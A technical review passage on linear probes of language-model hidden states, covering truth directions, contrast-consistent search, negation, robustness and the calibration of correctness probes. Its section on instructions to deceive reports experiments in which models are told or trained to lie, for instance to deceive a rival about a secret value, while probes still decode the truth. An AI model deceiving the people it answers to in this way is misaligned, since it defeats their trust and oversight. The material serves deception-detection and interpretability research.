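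Subtracting the dataset average before scaling can cause a subtler mistake. If the average in the example is (3, 6), subtracting it turns the two states into (−1, −2) and (1, 2). Scaling these to length 1 leaves two opposite vectors, which a linear probe separates perfectly, although the original states differed only in length. To remove length, researchers have to scale the original states before subtracting the average.

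### Correctness and calibration

None of these studies trained all three probes (on original states, scaled states and length alone) to predict whether a model's own answer was right and then measured the probes' calibration. Liu and colleagues predicted correctness, but they didn't scale each state to length 1, and they examined calibration only for the confidence models stated when asked.

Scaling states to length 1 could worsen calibration without changing accuracy. A logistic probe converts w·h − t into a probability. If t is zero and two states point the same way, but one is twice as long as the other, their scores might be 1 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. After scaling, both states get the same probability. The yes-or-no predictions are the same before and after scaling, so accuracy is unchanged. If the longer states were right more often, removing length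 would make the probabilities less informative. Carmichael's work on output probabilities suggests that the loss would be small, since length added almost nothing there after controlling for output confidence.

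## Probes for whether a statement is true

Scaling hidden states to length 1 hardly changed the accuracy of probes on TruthfulQA, so most of what those probes use lies in the direction of the state, which normalisation keeps. It is harder to establish whether that direction tracks truth in general or only something that correlates with truth in a particular set of statements.

### How to find a truth direction

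In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran LLaMA-13B on simple statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They recorded the hidden state at layer 13 for the final full stop, a token that true and false versions share.

There are two common ways to get a truth direction from hidden states. One is to take the difference of means, which is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. The other is to use the weights of a logistic regression probe.

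The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature then moves each statement by a random amount along (1, 1). The difference of means still points along (1, 0), the direction from false statements to true ones. Logistic regression tends towards the weights (1, −1), which cancel the unrelated feature and give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. It therefore separates the training data better, but its weights depend on which other features vary in that data. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the difference of means transferred slightly better to other datasets on average.

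Transfer to new topics is the main test of a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. Accuracy was above 92% with every technique. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a baseline classifier that receives only the wording of the statements. The baseline scored 0.49 on this transfer, while the published probes for a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model both scored 0.97, so shared wording doesn't explain the result.

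Probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" did much worse. The wording classifier scored 0.00, getting every statement the wrong way round. The probes scored 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned something about the numbers that goes with true statements for "larger than" but with false ones for "smaller than".

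Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes detected likely text instead of true text. They trained other probes on nonfactual passages that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes generally did poorly at separating true from false statements, especially where likelihood and truth were unrelated or inversely related. Moving a small group of hidden states along the truth direction made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false, so the models' outputs depend on this direction.

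These transfer tests evaluate a probe's direction but not its threshold. Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's own average before applying a probe, so a shift of the whole dataset along the truth direction couldn't cause errors. Someone checking a single new statement would have no dataset average to subtract.

### The trouble with negation

Azaria and Mitchell had shown earlier in 2023 that a small neural network trained on hidden states could separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the network failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw a related problem. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added.

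They favoured the explanation that a model represents truth, but a probe also picks up features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as this explanation predicts. They also considered that models might have no truth direction, or a separate one for each type of statement.

Bürger and colleagues gave the idea a definite form in 2024. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the model as:

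```
state = dataset average + t × g + t × p × q
```

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. After subtracting the average, the states are:

| Statement | True or false | State |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | g + q |
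| Paris is in Japan | False | −g − q |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | g − q |
| Paris is not in France | False | −g + q |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + q. If g and q are at right angles, the probe gives a true negated statement a score of ||g||² − ||q||². It therefore classifies negated statements correctly if g is longer than q, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and reverses true and false if q is longer.

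The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where early-layer probes got almost all negated statements wrong, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers g dominated. The two-direction picture thus seems to describe one stage in the model's processing, and a researcher who probed only one layer could reach any of three conclusions about negation, depending on the layer.

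The same study found that a truth direction appears in later layers when a statement takes more work to check. True and false statements about arithmetic and counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany") became separable much deeper in the model than statements of simple facts. Probes also transferred less well when a task required several steps.

### Searching without labels

Labels can be wrong if people don't know the answers or have biased views about them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels. CCS turns a yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, one text answering "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one of the two is right, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1.

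CCS trains a linear probe to reduce this loss, where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts:

```
consistency = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²
confidence  = min(p(yes), p(no))²
loss        = average of (consistency + confidence) over all pairs
```

The confidence term is there because a probe could satisfy the consistency term by always answering 0.5:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
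|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since a probe with all its answers reversed is just as consistent.

A probe could also reach zero loss by detecting only the word "Yes", since it would give 1 to one side of every pair and 0 to the other. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the "Yes" and "No" sides separately before training. They subtract each side's average state from every state on that side, then divide by that side's standard deviation. The word is the same throughout a side, so subtracting the average removes its contribution. Information about truth remains because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question, normalisation would remove that information too.

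### How a distracting feature survives

Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can find the wrong feature. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated several of their experiments and explained how this happens. In one experiment, each text consists of a film review, a claim that the review is positive or negative, and one of two random words, such as "banana" or "shed". The probe is meant to find whether the claim is right.

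Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so the word by itself can't separate them. But a model may also represent combinations of features. Suppose one coordinate of the state is 3 when "positive" occurs with "banana" or "negative" with "shed", and −3 otherwise:

| Claim and final word | Original value | After subtracting each side's average | After doing so within each word group |
|---|---|---|---|
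| Positive, banana | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Negative, banana | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Positive, shed | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Negative, shed | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With equally many texts of each kind, both sides average zero, so the usual normalisation changes nothing. A probe on this coordinate gives confident, opposite answers to the two texts in every pair, as CCS requires, but it detects the random word. If truth moves the states less than this combination does, CCS will tend to pick the combination.

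Laurito and colleagues' remedy, Cluster-Norm, works as follows:

1. Average the two states in each pair. One claim is right and the other wrong, so truth should cancel out, while the random word remains.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages.
3. Within each group, subtract the average of each side and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Train the probe on the results.

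They tested this on Mistral-7B. In a second experiment, the text included the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, which was right or wrong at random. Besides CCS, they tried a simpler method that takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. The accuracies were:

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
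| Direction of greatest variation | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Direction of greatest variation with Cluster-Norm | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The last row shows that the hidden states did contain the information. The usual normalisation left a stronger feature in place, and the search without labels found that feature instead. This explanation fits the random-word results better than the Alice results, because few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion.

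Cluster-Norm doesn't help when the prompt changes what the model represents as the right answer. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about common misconceptions, with and without an introduction describing a careful Professor Smith. CCS scored 0.76 with the introduction and 0.66 without it, and adding Cluster-Norm barely changed these scores (0.76 and 0.65). A probe might therefore find what a careful professor would say, which may differ from what the model would otherwise treat as true.

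CCS probes can also respond to the presence of a negating word without reflecting its meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Their probes became less consistent in the models that had separated opposite statements well, which suggests that the meaning of "not" had mattered in those models. But the statements were harmful or safe claims about groups of people, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual truth.

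### Typos and rephrasing

Most studies of transfer train a probe on one kind of statement and test it on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead altered the statements and trained new probes on the altered versions. If a new probe also fails, the problem isn't just that the old probe's direction no longer fits.

The researchers used ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and statements from four datasets. Changes to the statements included one to five typos, extra punctuation as often as every five characters, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity under the model. In an OLMo model, whose training data is public, versions with higher perplexity tended to have fewer matching phrases in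 that data (a correlation of −0.69).

They compared a linear probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a method called P(True), which asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple true and false statements, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any changes. AUROC then fell as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 or −0.46 for the two probes on hidden states and −0.64 for P(True). These are the neural network's slopes for four of the models:

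| Model | Simple statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

The fall was about as steep when Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, so the model's ability to answer a question didn't make the truth signal more robust.

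The differences between models are harder to interpret. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't be below −1. If the slopes keep each model's own scale of perplexity, a larger model could get a steeper slope simply because typos raise its perplexity less. A flat slope doesn't always indicate robustness either. The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3-4B was 0.00, with an error of 0.00, on all four datasets, which could mean that the probe never learned to separate true statements from false ones.

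Some of the fall may have causes other than a fragile representation of truth. Five typos in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable, and a model can't judge a statement about a city it can't identify. The drop in P(True) fits this explanation. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If damaged text takes more layers to process, the signal might have appeared in a later layer than the one they used.

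Two of the changes don't fit a simple account based on familiarity. Translation hardly raised perplexity but reduced the neural network's AUROC considerably. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two probes on hidden states. A probe can therefore separate true negated statements from false ones when it has trained on negated statements, and the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from applying probes trained on affirmative statements to negated ones.

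### Instructions to deceive

Long and colleagues studied how truth representations change when a prompt tells the model to lie. They asked models whether statements were true or false, using an honest prompt, a neutral one, and a deceptive one that told the model to assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell from 97.1% with the honest prompt to 10.3% with the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 97.9% to 15.9%. Mistral-7B, however, still answered correctly 92.2% of the time with the deceptive prompt.

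For Llama and Gemma, they trained linear probes at every layer, on the token just before the answer. The label was the answer the prompt called for, so under the deceptive prompt it was the opposite of the truth. With a probe based on Bürger and colleagues' general direction, the best layers reached these accuracies:

| Model | Honest prompt | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
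| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6% | 85.6% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.1% | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the factual information and changes its answer in later layers. The accuracies support the first claim, because a probe that predicts the opposite of the truth becomes a truth probe when its sign is reversed. But Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the accuracies can't show whether the direction stayed the same or reversed.

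They also used sparse autoencoders to compare which features were active under each prompt. The average features for the honest and neutral prompts were nearly the same at every layer of Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Those for the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. But each average includes both true and false statements, so the divergence could reflect the instruction itself rather than a change in how the model represents truth. An equally unusual instruction unrelated to honesty would have been a useful control.

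*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why such results are easy to misread. In its experiments, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be detecting either one. With a rival, they are opposites, so a probe that detects the required answer ranks the cases in exactly the wrong order.

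In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, a final-layer probe fitted only on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases. A probe fitted on both ally and rival cases, with the true value as the label, reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. The true value could therefore still be decoded from them, although the first result alone might suggest otherwise.

In Jayabahu's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, much of the apparent effect of an instruction to deceive rivals came from training a new probe for each version of the instruction. He tested 14 versions. When he fitted a new probe on the ally cases for each version, AUROC on the rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he used one probe, fitted on a reference version, it ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally cases.

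In these experiments the prompt states the secret value, so the probes may be picking up a copy of the input, which is easier than detecting knowledge the model acquired in training. Another limit is that the probes fitted on both kinds of case had about twice as many examples as those fitted on one kind.

### General truth or narrower cues

The main evidence for a general truth direction comes from the interventions and from probes that transfer between unrelated topics. However, probes often fail on statements unlike those they were trained on. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes for the correctness of a model's answers transferred between three sets of trivia-style questions, but not to specialised fields such as biology. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer worked only between probes with similar directions.

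Defenders of a general truth direction can reply that probes trained on two datasets may differ even if truth has the same direction in both. In the earlier example, truth moved the state along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature along (1, 1) pushed logistic regression towards (1, −1). If the unrelated feature in another dataset lay along (1, −1), logistic regression would tend towards (1, 1), at right angles to the first probe. Directions with a cosine similarity just under 0.5 are also far from orthogonal, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value.

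Training probes on more varied data also helps them transfer to new datasets. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), earlier work found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Broad transfer doesn't prove that there is a single general cue for truth, because a probe's weighted sum can combine many narrow ones. The paper proposes that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side. This fits the results on negation, where a probe trained on one type of statement picks up a mixture of the two.

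Familiarity alone is a weaker explanation. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the probability that models assigned to the key word in different kinds of statement. This probability was generally high for both true and false statements, lower for fictional ones, and lowest for statements made up for the study. Familiarity measured this way separates real subjects from invented ones better than it separates true statements from false ones. It could still affect how reliable a truth signal is, which would explain much of what Haller and colleagues found.

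The direction could instead represent agreement with what the training data usually asserts, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model. It would then also mark popular misconceptions as true, but it could still transfer between topics. Uncontroversial statements about cities and Spanish words can't distinguish this from a representation of truth, because what the training data usually asserts about them is also correct. A better test would be to train a probe on simple facts and apply it, unchanged, to common misconceptions.

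## Probes for whether the model's own answer is right

A correctness probe predicts whether a particular model's answer is right. Researchers train it on hidden states from either before or after the answer. A probe applied before the answer gives one score per question. This score can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but if the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question, it can't distinguish between them.

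### Early work on self-evaluation

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied both kinds of estimate in models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. To estimate correctness after the answer, they used P(True), which involves asking the model whether one of its own answers is true. To estimate it before the answer, they fine-tuned the model with an extra output to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the share of its own sampled answers that would be right. Because of this fine-tuning, P(IK) isn't simply a readout of the original hidden states.

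P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on discrimination, measured by AUROC. The examples therefore seem to have helped the model scale its estimates more than distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Similarly, after training on trivia questions, P(IK) helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a helpful document or hint, although it had been trained only on questions without such material.

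P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different training data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that part of the estimate was specific to the model.

### Reading the state before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler probe on six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model answered. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean state before right answers and the mean state before wrong ones. A question's score is the position of its state along this direction.

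They found the direction using trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier for each model that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

| Test questions | Probe on the hidden state | Classifier on the question's text |
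|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier did better than the probe in five of the six models, so much of what the probe detects there could be question difficulty. The results on other datasets are better evidence that hidden states carry more than that, because the text classifier transferred much less well to questions about people, cities and sums.

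The probe transferred well to simple sums, so its weakness is in word problems more than in arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report decent results when they trained and tested on the same dataset, so the probe fails on GSM8K mainly because the direction that predicts success on trivia doesn't predict success on word problems. This is possibly because a word problem takes several steps, and at the end of the question the model hasn't yet made the mistakes that will decide the outcome.

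Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for an answer. These questions scored lower along the direction than those the model attempted and got wrong, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also captures confidence. But they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, which alone would tend to give these questions low scores.

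The most extreme scores suggest that the score depends partly on familiarity. Among Mistral-7B's answers about birth years, the right ones with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One high-scoring wrong answer was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A direction that tracked how well known a person is would rank the answers in much the same way, and it would often predict whether an answer is right.

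The study measured only how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores aren't probabilities, and turning them into calibrated probabilities would require questions with known outcomes. Finding the direction requires few labelled questions. Performance was robust with 160, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

### Reading the state after the answer

When a model answers in full sentences, the strength of the correctness signal varies from token to token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that it is strongest at the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that make the answer right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens in "Hartford". The researchers used a second language model to find these tokens.

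They trained linear probes at different tokens in four Mistral and Llama models. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on Winobias (a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to) and on mathematical questions:

| Where the probe reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
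| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

On trivia, the probe at the end of the response did worse than the one at the end of the question, so reading the state after the answer is not always better. A researcher who probed only these two positions might conclude that the model had lost the signal, although it was strongest a few tokens before the end of the response.

The largest gain came in mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.72 at the end of the question to 0.92 at the answer. This fits the explanation that the outcome of a calculation isn't settled when the question ends.

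A probe applied after the model has answered can also compare different answers to one question. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a probe could identify the correct answer from the hidden states, although the model consistently generated a wrong one. Question difficulty can't explain this, because the question is the same for every answer. They evaluated their probes with AUROC, which measures discrimination but not calibration.

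### Calibration before and after solving

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model gave the probability that it would answer a question correctly, answered it, and then gave the probability that its answer was right. The probes' input was the hidden state at the last token of each request for a probability, just before the model gave its confidence.

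The probes were more accurate than the stated probabilities, with an AUROC higher by 0.05 to 0.11 before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. Their expected calibration error was lower by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logical questions, but in mathematics it was lower by only 0.01 before the answer and 0.06 after it.

The probes were trained on labelled answers to 60% of each set of questions, which taught them the overall rate of right answers. This explains part of the gain in calibration, as in the earlier comparison on Qwen3-14B. Kale had also selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, which the model couldn't have known. The higher AUROC is better evidence of additional information.

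Kale then asked whether a probe could predict before the answer what another probe would say after it. The method, called future confidence distillation, works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the states after the answer, using labels for right and wrong answers.
2. Record the probability this probe gives for each training question.
3. Train a second probe on the states before the answer to reproduce those probabilities.

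The second probe needs only the question when it is in use. These are its average AUROCs, compared with those of ordinary probes:

| Questions | Ordinary probe before the answer | Distilled probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, the calibration error was 0.161 for the ordinary probe, 0.133 for the distilled one and 0.104 for the probe after the answer.

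The distilled probe reads the same states as the ordinary one, so it can't have more information about the answer. It probably does better because it is trained on probabilities, which are more informative than labels of right or wrong. If a model gets two questions right, one easily and one by luck, both have the same label, but the probe that reads the states after the answer may give them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6. Some of the apparent weakness of probes read before the answer therefore comes from how they are trained rather than from information missing in the states.

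Kale reports that a distilled probe trained on 25 examples had a lower calibration error than an ordinary probe trained on 25 labels. The distilled probe had an advantage, because the probe that supplied its 25 target probabilities had learned from the full training set.

When Kale applied distilled probes to a new dataset of the same type, their calibration worsened but remained better than that of ordinary probes read before the answer. Results were much worse when the probes were applied to a different type, such as from factual to mathematical questions. So good calibration in this study depended on having labelled data of a similar kind.

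### Whether simple probes miss part of the signal

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether correctness has a complicated shape in the hidden states. If it did, linear probes would underestimate how much the model represents. The study covered 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and ran them on right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets, mainly TruthfulQA. It uses the terms "correctness" and "confidence", but its probes test whether a supplied answer is true. It measured only discrimination, which is how well true answers can be separated from false ones.

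Linear probes on the full states reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. Cho and colleagues then used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the label, and kept between 1 and 32 directions. Every model did best with two to eight. In GPT-2, AUROC was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32.

They infer that the remaining directions add mostly noise. Yet a linear probe on all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions reached 0.80, at least as good as the best result with a few directions. The fall to 0.62 may therefore result more from fitting many directions to a limited number of labels than from where the information lies.

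Within the selected directions, a simple rule worked as well as a trained probe. The rule averages the states for right answers and for wrong ones separately, then assigns a new answer to the group with the nearer average. More flexible classifiers, including ones with curved boundaries, came within 0.02 of the linear probe's AUROC. Using two or three averages for each group made the results slightly worse.

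This is evidence against one version of the idea that simple readouts miss the signal. If right answers formed several separate clusters within those directions, for example, the flexible classifiers should have done better. But partial least squares had already selected directions with a linear relation to the label, so it could have discarded a signal carried only by length. In the earlier example with four short vectors and the same four at twice the length, both groups average zero, so no direction has a linear relation to the label and partial least squares has nothing to select.

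Two other findings make a large hidden signal less likely. In the TruthfulQA data, correlations with the length of the state stayed below 0.15 in absolute value. Kale also tried nonlinear probes on the models' own answers and found that linear probes most consistently gave the best results. Neither finding rules out a more complicated signal, but researchers who have looked for one haven't found much.

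In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on questions with supplied answers. They scaled every hidden state to length 1, then averaged the difference between the states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. On school science questions from ARC-Challenge, the resulting direction gave an AUROC of 0.693 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to each answer. Some information about which answers are right therefore remains after length is removed. The study has no matching result for unscaled states, so it can't show how much information the scaling removed. It also didn't measure calibration.

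One of their comparisons shows that a probe can easily pick up the wrong feature. When they subtracted the state with no answer instead of the states with wrong answers, the resulting direction mostly captured the presence of an answer. It was far more consistent from question to question than the original direction, but it chose the right option only 35.1% of the time in the same Qwen model, compared with 61.1% for the original direction and 41.0% for the model's probabilities.

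### Changing the states along the probe's direction

Cho and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to every token's state at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B-Instruct while it answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. Without intervention, 56% of the answers were wrong. Pushing the states towards "correct" lowered this to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%, a full range of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions of the same size changed the error rate by less than one point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10 points.

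The later layers therefore respond to this direction in particular. But the effect is modest. Even the strongest push left more than half of Qwen's answers wrong. A direction that encouraged cautious or carefully worded answers could also reduce errors on questions about misconceptions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the direction to check its answers.

Cho and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from the states, after which a new probe performed at chance. This confirms that little other linear information about the label remained, but the test involved no change to the model's answers.

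### Where the probe gets its information

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be right could be reading a separate mechanism that the model uses to assess its knowledge, or it could be picking up traces of the computation that produces the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in *SCIURus*, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's state at the end of the question.

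In the main experiment, called causal tracing, the researchers first ran the model normally on a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" They then replaced the input vectors for the person's name with zeros, which removed the information the model needed. They repeated this second run many times, each time restoring the hidden state from the normal run at one layer and token.

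If the answer and the probe depend on the same parts of the model, each restoration should repair both by the same proportion. Suppose the damage lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.8 to 0 and the probe's score from 0.9 to 0.1. A restoration that brings the probability back to 0.4 should then bring the score back to 0.5. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the correct answer's probability.

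Teplica and colleagues also set the outputs of whole attention or feed-forward sublayers to zero. The sublayers that mattered most for accuracy tended to matter most for the probe too. This relation was stronger than chance would produce in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but in the median case it explained only a third of the variation.

They conclude that the probe relies mainly on the parts of the model that produce the answer. Some overlap was inevitable, however, because the probe reads the state from which the model produces its answer, and both the probe and the answer need the person's name. A probe that measured only how familiar the name was would also depend on the layers that process the name.

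In one exception, the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's score but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google". The computations behind the score and the answer can therefore differ. The tracing experiment left out questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, so it provides little evidence about confident mistakes. It mainly measured how closely two effects matched, and it doesn't show how well the probe's calibration holds on new tasks.

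### Transfer between tasks

Correctness probes often fail on tasks that require a different skill from the task they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred between tasks that rely on similar abilities, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, transferred probes were no better than scores based on the model's logits, and sometimes worse.

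The studies with supplied answers found the same pattern. A probe that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA averaged an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, it scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC on new ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models, but barely helped GPT-2.

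Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction from ARC's science questions also helped models answer questions on biology and world history, but made them worse at choosing the natural continuation of a sentence in HellaSwag. Its cosine similarity with directions from other tasks was at most about 0.31.

Success with supplied answers doesn't guarantee success with answers a model has written itself. Armstrong and colleagues ran one test on a model's own answers and found no gain. They generated five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose among them. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. They attribute this to the difference in format between short supplied answers and long generated ones. The results on exact answer tokens support this explanation, because the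 final token of a long response can be a poor place to probe.

### Accuracy and consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation for these failures. They fine-tuned ten open models, together with a linear probe, to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each model would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from training.

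They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is high when the model puts most of its probability on a single option, whether or not that option is right:

```
consistency = 1 − entropy / (largest possible entropy)
```

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if its preferred option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

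Near the training data, the trained predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the models were tested on science or medicine. Across individual questions, predictions shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the distance from the training data grew.

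Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge because it comes from the model's own state and is available for any question. Tracking accuracy is more like third-person knowledge, since the model learns from labels which topics it tends to get right, as an outside observer could. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. It also persisted when the probe read the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared, so the consistency signal isn't just a copy of the final logits.

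The study used correlation, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration, but its plots show a serious calibration problem. On medical questions, Qwen's predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Many of these questions received high scores, although the training could have taught the model to score them near zero.

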